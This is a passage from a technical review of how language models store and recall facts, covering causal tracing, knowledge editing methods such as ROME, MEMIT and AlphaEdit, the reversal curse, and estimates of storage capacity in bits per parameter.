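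He then scored neurons with the knowledge-neuron method on 20 factual prompts. On average, 7.3 of the top 20 neurons for each prompt belonged to his group of 27, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance. Eight of the 27 appeared in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts. If these neurons stored particular facts, different ones should have scored highly for a prompt about Paris than for one about Jupiter.

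Silencing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average, while silencing attention heads lowered it by 1.4 points. Balogh concludes that the information arrives through attention and that these neurons only strengthen or weaken it.

The rise is odd because a positive score means that silencing that neuron alone should lower the probability of the right answer. Either some of the 20 neurons had negative scores, or silencing them together had a different effect from silencing them one at a time. In either case, a high rank is poor evidence that a neuron supplies the answer.

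These results come from one layer of a small model, and Balogh leaves open whether they apply to BERT. In BERT, Dai and colleagues had found the opposite pattern, with neurons that supported the right answer and mostly differed between relations. Balogh's findings are also limited evidence about ROME, which usually edits middle layers. He accepts that middle feed-forward layers may promote the right answer, while the last layer mostly corrects predictions that are nearly complete.

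### How influence and storage come apart

A small invented network shows how these results can arise. Two layers contribute amounts $a$ and $b$ to the score for "Paris", and a later component multiplies their sum by $g$:

$$\text{score for Paris} = g\,(a+b), \qquad a=4,\quad b=2,\quad g=1$$

| Intervention | Score for Paris | Score for Rome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Silence the layer that contributes $a$ | 2 | 0 |
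| Silence it, and $b$ rises to 6 to compensate | 6 | 0 |
| Set $g$ to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Add 10 to the score for Rome in a later layer | 6 | 10 |

Setting $g$ to zero has the largest effect on "Paris", but $g$ contains no information about Paris. Setting it to zero could have the same effect on the location of every other landmark. If researchers test only one fact, a control point like $g$ can look like the most important place for that fact.

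The third row shows the opposite mistake, because the layer that contributes $a$ does hold part of the answer. The alternative recall paths that Hochman and colleagues found could hide the loss of that layer in this way.

In the last row, the edit succeeds although everything that produced "Paris" is still there. Hase and colleagues think that ROME often overrides a fact in this way. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to. They also see a problem with this idea. Swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so it should matter where information enters. One strong added signal may disrupt later layers less than reordering the whole computation.

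### Edits at random places

If an edit can override what the model already does, its success shows only that the edited place can control the answer. To show more, researchers must compare the edit with equally good edits elsewhere in the model. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) makes this comparison for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads.

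One study used probes to find the 16 heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a "truthful" direction to these heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same to random heads often had no noticeable effect. This is weaker evidence that the 16 heads are special than it seems, because the comparison favored them. The directions came from the same activations as the probes, so heads that separated true and false answers poorly would also have poor directions.

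Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these edits, the random sets often did as well as the chosen set, and both came close to fine-tuning attention weights throughout the model. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five worked just as well, although none had scored highly with the probes.

Truthfulness is a general behaviour, and these edits changed attention heads, so the result may not hold for facts in feed-forward layers. But the study shows that comparing edits at different places can mislead if the edits at the other places are poor.

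### What tracing still identifies

Researchers who use tracing can reply that they don't need the method to find one exact layer. Hase and colleagues agree that tracing helped reveal the role of early-to-middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject. Park and Jo found the same region in LLaDA and Dream, even though these models can use the text on both sides of the subject.

Editing tests also support the choice of token. In LLaDA-1.5, a related model, edits worked 95 per cent of the time at the subject's last token, 68 per cent at its first and 41 per cent at the token after the subject. But tracing and editing didn't match in a smaller model, DiffuGPT-m, where tracing was strongest at the subject's first token and edits still worked best at the last.

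The broad range of layers also seems fairly stable. In *Moir*, tracing located recall in layers 2 to 8 of Llama-3.1-8B, and the peaks were similar in the ordinary and instruction-tuned versions of each model. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the last subject token mattered most in four models. But in GPT-J, formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule depended most on layers 2 to 4, and examples of it on layers 13 to 15. The right range may depend on the kind of knowledge.

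Tracing can also improve on an arbitrary choice of layers. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), layers chosen by tracing beat the last three layers on four of five measures. The largest gain was on a test of generalisation, where the score rose from 70.9 to 75.0. But the last three layers are a weak baseline, and a method that chose layers separately for each input scored 76.3 on the same test.

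These results justify using tracing to narrow the search before testing edits directly, but they don't show that the traced region stores the facts. The model first has the whole name available at the last token of the subject, so we would expect information about the subject to enter the residual stream there, whichever weights supply it.

### An experiment that could separate them

An edit is a poor test of storage because the researcher supplies the new answer. A better test would move content that the network learned by itself.

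Researchers could train two copies of a network from the same random start, on the same texts in the same order, except that an invented tower is in Paris in one copy's texts and in Rome in the other's. They would then replace the weights suspected of storing the fact in the Paris copy with those from the Rome copy. If those weights store the tower's location, the Paris copy should now answer "Rome" and answer everything else as before. A control point such as $g$ should be nearly identical in both copies, so transferring it should change nothing.

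If researchers instead move all the other weights and leave the suspected ones in place, the answer should still be "Paris". They would also need to swap random sets of weights of the same size, to check that the result doesn't just come from the number of weights moved.

Training could make the two copies so different that a part transplanted from one might not work in the other. The result would also apply most directly to facts learned the way the invented one was, and the model may store a fact it learned from thousands of texts differently. If the answer changed to "Rome" for some wordings of the question but stayed "Paris" for others, the swapped part would contain only some of what the network had stored about the tower.

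## Is a fact stored once? Evidence from rephrasing, reversal and editing

If a network stored the Eiffel Tower's location in a single entry, it would have to use that entry to answer every question about the location. A network that could answer one question could then answer the others, as long as it could interpret them, and one edit would change all the answers. Researchers have tested the first prediction by training models on facts in one form and asking about them in another, and the second by editing a fact and asking about its consequences.

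### Reciting a text and answering questions about it

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained language models on biographies of invented people, which let them control how often and in what form each fact appeared. Their models could recite a biography and still fail simple questions about it, unless the training text stated the facts in varied forms. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2026), by Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues, describes a model that first learned the biographies and then practised answering questions about some of the people. It answered 9.7 per cent of questions about the others correctly, compared with 88.6 per cent when the biographies and practice questions were mixed from the start.

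Zhang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Llama 3.2, a model with three billion parameters. They wrote one biography for each of 10,000 invented people, with six facts in a fixed order. They trained the model on questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each fact, in the order the facts appear in the biography.

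| Fact | Biographies first, then questions | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 78.9 | 89.0 |
| Birth city | 47.8 | 89.4 |
| University | 21.7 | 79.4 |
| Job | 19.1 | 74.5 |
| Employer | 16.4 | 64.8 |
| Blood type | 31.3 | 51.3 |

The model trained in two stages could still complete the biographies with 97.2 per cent accuracy, so it hadn't forgotten them. But it had learned each employer at the end of a long passage that included the person's name, birth date, university and job, while a question about the employer gives only the name. The later a fact came in the biography, the less often the model could retrieve it from the name alone. Blood type was an exception, probably because there are only eight types to guess from.

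Measurements inside the model fit this explanation. A linear probe trained on the model's activations for questions worked much worse on activations for the full biography, but the gap nearly closed when the biography was cut to one sentence. So the model seems to have linked the employer to a stretch of text rather than to the person and the relation "works for". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that facts are the units of memory, at least after two-stage training. Mixed training brought the model closer to storing facts in the usual sense. The paper hasn't been peer-reviewed, but a second model, Pythia, showed the same pattern with lower scores.

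### The reversal curse

Reversing a fact is a harder test than rephrasing it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented celebrities, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact came in 30 wordings, but the description and the name were always in the same order. Other facts in the training data appeared in both orders, to help the model learn that the order doesn't matter.

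When the description came first in training, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name for 96.7 per cent of descriptions but the right description for only 0.1 per cent of names. When the name came first, accuracy was 50 per cent in the trained order and zero in reverse. In that reverse test, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one, so there was no sign of a weak memory that a better prompt might have brought out.

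Models can easily reverse a statement when the prompt contains it, so they can treat the two statements as equivalent. They fail only when they have to recall the fact from their weights.

Berglund and colleagues also found a difference between the two directions for real people. GPT-4 could name a parent of a famous person 79 per cent of the time. Given those parents' names, it identified the famous child only 33 per cent of the time, even though they counted one correct answer in ten attempts as a success. For instance, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to identify her son. This is weaker evidence because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training texts, which probably included some facts in both orders and many in only one.

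### Why an association has a direction

The reversal curse is what we would expect if feed-forward layers store keys and values. Let $k$ be the key for Hawthorne and $v$ the value for his composition, both of length one. Storing the association adds the matrix $vk^{T}$ to the weights, and this matrix treats the two vectors very differently:

$$(vk^{T})\,k = v, \qquad (vk^{T})\,v = (k\cdot v)\,v \approx 0$$

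Multiplying the matrix by the key retrieves the value, but multiplying it by the value retrieves almost nothing if the two vectors are nearly orthogonal. The transposed matrix would recover the key from the value, but a transformer never runs its layers backwards. The model therefore needs two associations to recall a fact in both directions.

The Hopfield network behaves differently because its weights are symmetric. If one pattern includes both the composer and the composition, the network can complete it from either half. The reversal curse is therefore evidence against this kind of distributed memory in language models. It is only weak evidence against distributed patterns in general, since an association that works in only one direction can still involve thousands of neurons.

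*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that ordinary training on a sentence of the form "A is B" directly reinforces the prediction of B from A, but not of A from B. Models trained in other ways can do better on reversal tasks. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, reached about 80 per cent accuracy on a reversal task on which Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues greatly improved performance by training models on both ordinary text and reversed text in which the words within each name kept their normal order.

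### Do better models join the two directions?

These fixes could work by creating a single fact that the model can use both ways, or by adding a second entry for the reverse question. To find out which, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained BERT to fill in hidden words and Gemma 3 4B to reproduce full sentences from copies with parts hidden. On reversed facts about invented celebrities, BERT scored 86.4 per cent and Gemma 45.0 per cent. Both scores fell to zero when training never hid the name that the reverse question asks for. The models therefore learned to answer the reverse question only through practice at predicting that name.

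Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' activations just before the answer for 20 facts and their reverses. The activations for the two directions remained far apart, and a linear classifier couldn't reliably distinguish the difference in activations between a fact and its reverse from the difference between that fact and certain other facts. They conclude that the models store the two directions as separate entries. This evidence is weaker than the training result because the model is about to produce a different name in each case, so its activations would probably differ even if both answers came from the same weights.

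Another approach can produce some reversal without training on the reverse question. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added sentences that seem to contain no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". Suppose Bob is Alice's husband. In the simplified table below, each number is the strength of the link from a name in the question to a name in the answer, and $x$ is the missing reverse link.

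| Answer | Question about Alice | Question about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | $x$ |
| Bob | 1 | 1 |

Under certain assumptions, training a one-layer transformer favours weights with a small nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The norm is low when the columns of the matrix resemble one another. For a table with two rows and two columns, its square is the sum of the squared entries plus twice the size of the determinant:

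$$\|M\|_*^2 = 3 + x^2 + 2\,|1-x|$$

This expression is smallest at $x=1$, so training creates the reverse link. The model then has to use the word "wife" or "husband" in the question to pick between the two names. Without the extra sentences, both diagonal entries are zero and the expression becomes $(1+|x|)^2$, which is smallest at $x=0$, so the reverse link never forms.

Ma and colleagues tested the idea on a one-billion-parameter Llama model with 100 randomly matched couples. When trained on the forward facts alone, the model answered none of the reverse questions correctly. Adding the extra sentences raised its accuracy to about 50 per cent, but only when they were written as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" instead of the simpler sentence about Alice's name. The longer sentence nearly states the reverse fact, because the model also learns that Alice's husband is Bob. Accuracy was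 nearly 100 per cent for names of one token and only 10 per cent for names of three. The result suggests that a model can sometimes use the same weights to recall a fact in both directions, but not that ordinary models have learned to do this.

### Concepts that change roles

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suspect that the reversal curse arises because a transformer represents the same concept, such as a person, in one way when reading the name and in another when about to produce it. If so, a fact learned with Bob as the answer wouldn't help when the question is about Bob.

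To test this, they replaced each person's name with a single learned vector. Standard transformers then learned to reverse new facts after seeing other facts in both directions. Their mean reciprocal rank was between 0.81 and 0.98, on a scale where 1 means the right answer always comes first and 0.5 could mean it always comes second. When each person had a two-token name instead, accuracy fell to zero.

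Next, Wang and Sun trained models to predict the internal representation of the next person rather than the name. This made reversal possible with names too, but people with similar names interfered with one another. Let $a$ and $b$ be the representations of two people in the same training step, and let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the activations of the neurons that produce them. Apart from some details, one step of training with learning rate $\eta$ and loss $L$ changes $a$ by

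$$\Delta a = -\eta\left(\|\alpha\|^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} + (\alpha\cdot\beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}\right)$$

The second term is a change meant for the other person. It grows with the overlap between their activations, much as the ROME edit to the Eiffel Tower also affected outputs about the Louvre. When 20 people shared each first or last name, the deeper models' performance could fall almost to zero. Memory layers, which activate only a few of a very large number of units at once, reduced the interference. But they didn't help ordinary transformers, so separate units weren't enough without a common representation for both roles.

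These experiments give the concept view some of its best support. A network can use a fact in both directions if it links two concepts that each keep the same representation in either role. But the experiments also suggest that ordinary models often lack such concepts, at least for new names. The Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku seem to conflict with this, because they acted both as the result of one step and as the starting point of the next. Training texts mention Texas in many contexts and in both roles, so a model may form a common representation for Texas but not for a person named in 30 similar sentences.

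### Different parameters for different tasks

Even without reversal, a model can recall a fact in one task but not in another. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed 230 facts through 105 training snapshots of OLMo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters. They tested the facts in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false judgments.

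If all the formats used the same entry, a model that could retrieve a fact in one format should also be able to retrieve it in any other format it had mastered. Elhelo and colleagues counted a format as mastered once the model could reliably retrieve at least a quarter of the facts in it. In 47.9 per cent of 1,031 testable cases, the model did not retrieve the fact in the second format by the expected time. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the figure was 50.3 per cent.

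Some of these failures could still come from a single entry that becomes stronger during training. Recognising Paris in a list takes less knowledge than producing the name, so a weak entry might be enough for multiple choice but not for an open question. The results partly fit this explanation. With true-or-false judgments excluded as the second format, facts that had emerged in formats such as multiple choice carried over on time in 3 to 42 per cent of cases, compared with 40 to 90 per cent for facts that had emerged in formats that require producing the answer. But even the second group often failed to carry over.

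The team also looked for separate parameters in four finished models. For each fact and format, they trained a mask that selects a small set of neurons and attention heads. Removing the set should damage recall of that fact in that format, but not recall of the same fact in other formats or of other facts in the same format. The set's activations should also restore the answer when placeholder tokens replace the subject in the prompt.

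They found such sets for all five relations they tested. For countries' official languages in OLMo 2 7B, removing a set cut accuracy on its target by 29 to 89 per cent, depending on the format. Other results changed by 8 per cent at most. Putting the set's activations into a prompt without the country's name recovered 69 to 102 per cent of the lost accuracy. The method prevented sets for different formats from sharing components, but they shared almost none even without that rule.

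This is strong evidence that recall in different formats depends on different parts of the network, but it is less clear that each part stores its own copy of the fact. The formats could share one copy and use separate routes to carry the answer to the output. Breaking a route would then damage only one format, and activations taken from late in that route could restore the answer even if the route's weights didn't store the fact. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that a set may not hold the whole fact.

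Removing a set had different effects when Gemma 2 9B reasoned in writing before it answered. When the questions asked which country a landmark is in, removing the set for the format in use lowered accuracy by 20 to 72 per cent for direct answers, but by only 12 to 30 per cent when the model reasoned first. Removing a set for another format lowered accuracy by at most 8 per cent for direct answers, but by 11 to 31 per cent with reasoning. Written reasoning therefore seems to draw on several formats. Someone who removed a dangerous fact and checked only direct answers could miss that the model can still reach it by reasoning.

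### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

The second prediction concerns edits. Suppose that an editor changes the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome and that the model now answers "Rome" to the direct question. Several other answers should change as well:

| Question | Correct answer after the edit | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | Italy | The new city and that city's country |
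| Which landmarks are near it? | The Colosseum and others in Rome | The new city and the locations of other landmarks |
| What are the main landmarks of Paris? | A list without the Eiffel Tower | The edited fact in reverse |
| How tall is the Eiffel Tower? | The same as before | A separate fact about the same subject |

Researchers call these consequences ripple effects. Roi Cohen and colleagues introduced RippleEdits, a test set for them, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2024). Elhelo and colleagues note that Cohen's team found that edits often fail to carry over to related questions.

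The failure on the reverse question is the easiest to explain. If the key for Paris is nearly orthogonal to the Eiffel Tower's, a ROME edit to the tower's location hardly changes the output for Paris, and the model can still list the tower among the city's landmarks. Wang and Sun cite earlier evidence that edits don't update the reverse direction.

The edit may or may not change the model's answer about the country. If the model works out the country from the city, the answer should change to Italy. But the model was probably also trained on many statements that the Eiffel Tower is in France, and may link the two directly. In Claude, Lindsey and colleagues found both an indirect and a direct route from Dallas to Austin. Meng and colleagues' edited model placed Liberty Island near Loch Lomond, which shows that at least some consequences can follow from a single edit.

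If the model still answers "France", that is therefore not evidence against separate facts. A database with one column for cities and another for countries would give the same inconsistent answers if someone changed only the city. The unchanged country does count against the stronger claim that the model derives related facts from a single entry. It is also harder to explain on the concept view, which predicts that moving the tower's link from Paris to Rome should also change its country to Italy, unless the model has shortcuts that bypass the city.

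### Questions that need several steps

MQuAKE pairs factual edits with questions that take several steps to answer. After an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, a model might have to name the official language of the country where the tower stands. The order of a transformer's layers makes such questions hard to answer even when the edit succeeds.

Suppose we edit layers 3 to 8 of a model to change Rome's country from Italy to Spain, then ask which country the Colosseum is in. If the model first recalls that the Colosseum is in Rome, it may do so only in the middle layers, after the edited layers have already processed the token. The edit then can't affect the next step, from Rome to its country. The model needs Rome's country in later layers to take that step, so it may have learned the same fact at more than one depth. If the model writes "Rome" before naming the country,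 the new token passes through the early layers, where the edit can take effect.

Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, describe the steps in terms of two groups of neurons. Value neurons directly raise the probability of the answer. Query neurons may contain nothing about the answer, but their output vectors match the input vectors of value neurons and so activate them. The score for a value neuron $v$ is the change in the log probability of the answer $w$ when its output joins the existing stream $h$, and the score for a query neuron $q$ is its match with the value neuron's key $k$:

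$$I_{\text{value}} = \log p(w \mid h + v) - \log p(w \mid h), \qquad I_{\text{query}} = q\cdot k$$

When the researchers silenced the 100 highest-scoring query neurons in layers 16 and 18 of GPT-J, performance on two-step questions fell by 46.2 and 61.9 per cent respectively, and the number of active value neurons in layers 17 to 19 fell from 77 to 17. Query neurons seem to carry an intermediate result, such as Rome, to the neurons that supply the next answer. This fits a chain of concepts better than a separate entry for each question. However, the paper places some of GPT-J's value neurons in layers 28 to 30, although the model has only 28 layers, so the details need care.

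The proposed editing method, ACE, changes layers of both kinds. The table compares it with earlier methods, including PMET, a variant of MEMIT. The figures are percentages of correct answers to MQuAKE questions that the unedited models could almost always answer.

| Editing method | GPT-J, direct question | GPT-J, several steps | Qwen3-8B, direct question | Qwen3-8B, several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
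| Fine-tuning | 98.4 | 3.5 | 97.1 | 2.2 |
| ROME | 64.2 | 35.0 | 51.8 | 28.8 |
| MEMIT | 62.8 | 38.6 | 53.6 | 18.7 |
| PMET | 81.6 | 37.0 | 75.6 | 20.8 |
| ACE | 99.8 | 46.5 | 99.4 | 58.2 |

Fine-tuning shows the gap most clearly, since the models learned almost all the new answers but could hardly ever use them as steps towards another. ACE narrowed the gap, so part of the failure came from the choice of layers. On GPT-J, ACE scored lower than MEMIT when only one fact in the chain had changed (45.3 against 64.3 per cent), but much higher when four had changed (43.3 against 8.2 per cent). ACE also uses questions with several steps during editing, so it may succeed by changing the fact in each place where such questions need it. We would expect this if the model holds the fact more than once.

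### Storage or inference?

A model can fail a multi-step question even if an edit has changed every copy of the fact, because it also has to combine facts correctly. Researchers can separate the two problems by putting the new fact in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to have stored it in its weights. Models succeed at simple reversal when the fact is in the prompt, so the reversal curse is a problem of storage or recall. The results are less clear for more complicated questions.

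Cheng, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *COMPKE*, built 11,924 questions that involve lists, conditions and combinations of facts. One question is where two films were both shot, after an edit adds two cities to one film's locations. They tested MeLLo, which keeps edited facts in an external memory and supplies them through the prompt. It scored 39.47 per cent with GPT-4o mini and 3.83 per cent with Qwen2.5-3B. MeLLo never changes the model's weights, so neither score can reflect how they store the new fact.

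Low scores on such questions are therefore, on their own, poor evidence about units of memory. The MQuAKE results are more useful because they include a comparison with unedited models, which correctly answered over 98 per cent of the same kind of question. These models could evidently combine facts learned in ordinary training, but were much less successful with facts inserted by an editor. Original knowledge may be available at several depths and in several formats because it appeared in many contexts during training, while an edit usually adds a fact in only one context.

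Single edits also look less successful under stricter tests. ROME scored nearly perfectly in the tests by Meng and colleagues, but these required only that the new answer rank above the old one, so a third answer could still rank above both. Yang and colleagues tested what a user would see, by checking whether the model actually gave the new answer to a direct question. ROME then scored 64.2 per cent on GPT-J and 51.8 per cent on Qwen3-8B. The stricter measure probably explains only part of the drop, because the models and facts were also different.

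### Thousands of edits

Someone who keeps a model up to date would have to make edits continually. Suppose that every edit shifts an unrelated output by 5 per cent of a full edit, as in the earlier example, but now in a random direction along one line. The shifts partly cancel, so after $n$ edits the typical total is

$$0.05\sqrt{n}$$

This reaches the size of a full edit after 400 edits and five times that size after 10,000. GPT-J collapses under repeated ROME edits, but MEMIT does much less damage. These results fit neither a table of fully separate entries nor a memory in which facts can't be changed independently at all.

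A method called AlphaEdit, published by Junfeng Fang and colleagues in 2024, tries to prevent the disturbance with a projection. Let $K_0$ contain the keys of facts that should stay the same. If a matrix $P$ removes every component that lies along those keys, then $PK_0=0$. Multiplying any planned update $\Delta$ by $P$ gives

$$(W+\Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 + \Delta PK_0 = WK_0$$

so the layer's output for the protected keys doesn't change. The vectors that $P$ leaves untouched form what is called the null space of the protected knowledge.

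In the earlier example with the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, the keys were $(1,0,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8,0)$. Removing the part of the tower's key that lies along the Louvre's leaves $(0.64,-0.48,0)$. This vector has a dot product of 0.64 with the tower's key and zero with the Louvre's. An editor can therefore divide the update by 0.64 to give the tower its full change and leave the Louvre unchanged.

This protection requires a larger update. The projected update in this example has to be 1.25 times as large as the original, or about 3.2 times as large if the two keys had a dot product of 0.95. If the protected keys covered every direction in the layer, no exact edit would be possible. Editors therefore have to estimate which directions matter from a sample of text, and facts that the sample misses may still be changed by the edit.

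That such a projection is possible supports a modest version of separate storage, in which facts share weights but have keys that an editing method can tell apart. The projection doesn't solve the problem of ripple effects and may make it worse. If the protected keys include the one that leads from Paris to its landmarks, the projection preserves the old list, which still includes the Eiffel Tower.

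## How much a network can store, and whether facts sit apart from skills

Some ways of storing facts need far more weights than others. If storing the facts a network can recall in a particular format would take more weights than the network has, the network can't be using that format. Researchers can therefore use capacity to rule out some accounts of storage without finding a particular fact in the weights.

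### The fewest bits a set of facts needs

Suppose a network has to learn $N$ facts, each with $V$ equally likely answers. There are $V^N$ possible sets of answers. If the weights hold $B$ bits in total, they can be in at most $2^B$ different states, and each state produces one set of answers. A network that can learn any of the sets must therefore satisfy

$$2^B \ge V^N, \qquad \text{so} \qquad B \ge N\log_2 V$$

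Storing a million facts, each with 1,024 possible answers, takes at least 10 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, that is 5 million parameters. If each fact instead had its own neuron, in a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, every neuron would have 2,000 weights. The same facts would then take 2 billion parameters, 400 times as many.

The bound applies only to facts that don't help predict one another. If every landmark on a list were in Paris, a network could learn one rule instead of the list. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) points out that a designer could also build one particular list into the network's structure. Researchers therefore measure capacity with randomly generated data.

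### Bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li again used biographies of invented people, this time up to 10 million of them, to train models similar to GPT-2. Each person had a random gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, which together amount to 47.6 bits. To measure how much of this a model had learned, they used the probability $p$ that it gave to the right answer. For a fact with $V$ possible answers, the model has learned

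$$\log_2 V + \log_2 p$$

bits. With 1,024 possible answers, a model that guesses has learned nothing, while one that gives the right answer a probability of one-half has learned 9 of the 10 bits. They also counted the information in the names, because the model has to learn which of 160 million possible names occur. For a million people this adds about 7.3 bits each, for a total of some 55 million bits.

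When training presented each fact 1,000 times, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. This held for models with between one million and 500 million parameters, whether they were deep or wide. With 100 presentations, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits each made almost no difference, but rounding them to 4 bits cut storage to 0.7 bits per parameter.

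These numbers imply a limit on how many copies of its facts a model can keep. If a model stores 2 bits of facts per 8-bit weight, it has room for at most four complete copies in separate weights. A model at that capacity could hold some facts more than once, as the work on alternative recall paths and question formats suggests, but it couldn't hold a separate copy of every fact for every kind of question.

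Allen-Zhu and Li also removed the feed-forward layers altogether. With 1,000 presentations, the remaining parameters still stored about 2 bits each, so attention layers can store facts too. With 100 presentations, removing the feed-forward layers reduced the figure by a factor of more than 1.5, so facts may be easiest to store in those layers.

Capacity is less useful for telling whether a model has stored a fact or a text. Models trained on a single biography per person, repeated 1,000 times, also reached almost 2 bits per parameter, although they could hardly use the facts to answer questions. Models trained on 40 different versions of each biography reached about the same figure, so the varied wording took up little extra room, which suggests that the models didn't store each version separately.

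Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used uniformly random data instead of biographies. They distinguish unintended memorization, which is what a model contains about its particular training set, from what it contains about the process that generated the data. Random data has no patterns to learn, so a model can improve its predictions only by memorizing. GPT-style models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. With ordinary text, memorization rose until the models were full, then fell as they began to generalize.

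*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same approach with random labels and measured only 0.78 bits per parameter. Its models were tiny, and the smallest stored about 4,900 bits. The paper describes its measurements as storage achieved in particular runs, not as upper limits.

| Measurement | What the models learned | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 presentations | Invented biographies | 2 |
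| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 presentations | Invented biographies | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random data | 3.6 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 |

Part of the difference probably comes from what the researchers count. A model trained on biographies also has to learn English sentences, which take up weights but add nothing to the score, while every token of random data counts. The models and the amount of training also differ. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) bases a range of 2 to 4 bits on the results for biographies and random data, but the random-label result shows that a different setup can give a figure well below it.

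All these figures are far above the 0.005 bits per parameter that one neuron per fact would allow in the example (10 bits per 2,000 parameters). GPT-2 XL has about 307,000 neurons, so it could store at most 307,000 facts if each needed its own neuron. At 2 bits per parameter, its 1.5 billion parameters could hold about 300 million facts of 10 bits each. This is strong evidence that a full network shares its neurons among facts. It is weaker evidence about a large model with spare capacity, which could still reserve neurons for a few important facts. It also isn't evidence against neurons for concepts such as Obama, because one such neuron can help to recall many facts.

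### How shared neurons can hold separate facts

The simplest way to share weights is the linear associative memory behind ROME, which adds up one product of a value and a key for each fact:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i k_i^{T}$$

Suppose the keys and values are random vectors of length one with $d$ numbers each. For a stored key, the right value gets a score of about 1. Each of the other facts adds a random error of about $1/d$ to the score of a wrong value, so the typical total error is

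$$\frac{\sqrt{N}}{d}$$

With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 facts, the error is 0.1, and the network nearly always recalls the right value. If stored facts can overlap slightly, as in superposition, the number a network can hold grows roughly with the number of weights, $d^2$, instead of with the number of dimensions, $d$. Beyond that, interference makes recall fail, as in a Hopfield network.

*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* used this idea to prove that transformers can come close to the lower bound. However, its guarantee for feed-forward layers requires about $N(\log V)^{12}$ parameters instead of $N\log V$, and it assumes that the vectors point in random directions, while embeddings in real models are more clustered.

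Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, closed most of this gap by having the neurons turn each key into a short code for the answer, which a final matrix expands into a full vector. The code can be short because a random projection to a number of dimensions proportional to $\log V$ usually leaves the right answer with the highest score. Producing each number in the code takes about two parameters per fact. If 40 numbers are enough, a fact takes about 80 parameters, compared with 2,000 for a dedicated neuron.

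The layer size needed to store facts also depends on how easy the answers are to tell apart. Dugan and colleagues measured this from the geometry of the answers' embeddings, and their measure predicted the required size almost perfectly, both for layers they constructed and for layers trained in the usual way. The trained layers still needed about 20 times fewer parameters than the constructed ones. The same constraint seems to apply to both kinds of layer, but they may not store facts by the same mechanism.

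In July 2026, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, gave a construction that is closer to the associative memory. A "Hebbian" memory is one built by adding up products of keys and values, as above. Their layer computes

$$B\,(Ax \odot Gx)$$

where $A$ and $G$ are random matrices, $\odot$ multiplies two lists number by number, and $B$ contains the sum over all the facts. The strength with which an input $z$ retrieves the fact with key $k$ is then approximately $(k\cdot z)^2$. Squaring makes small overlaps much smaller, so an overlap of 0.1 becomes 0.01. With $m$ neurons, $d$ dimensions and $N$ facts, the right answer's lead over any other answer is at least

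$$1 - c\,\sqrt{\frac{N\log N}{md}}$$

for some constant $c$. The lead stays positive if the number of parameters, which is proportional to $md$, grows in line with $N\log N$. That matches the lower bound when there are as many possible answers as facts, although the construction needs somewhat more bits if each weight has limited precision.

Nearly every neuron in this layer contributes to every fact, yet the facts remain separate, like the two memories in the Hopfield network. The construction doesn't show that training produces such layers.

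A layer that stores facts perfectly may still be of little use to the rest of the model. Other words in the prompt affect what attention delivers, so it never exactly matches the stored key. Garcia and colleagues found that a transformer could use the facts reliably only when the right answer scored well above the others. Denser storage is also likely to be more fragile. Dugan and colleagues could store more facts by spreading the answers' embeddings more evenly, but the transformer then retrieved a smaller share of them, because small changes in the input had larger effects on the output.

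### Facts in the embeddings

A network may be able to store facts in the embeddings of their subjects instead of in its neurons. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) describe such a network in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. The embedding of "Eiffel Tower" is a sum of parts, such as one for its location and one for its height, and the feed-forward layer only selects the part needed to answer the question.

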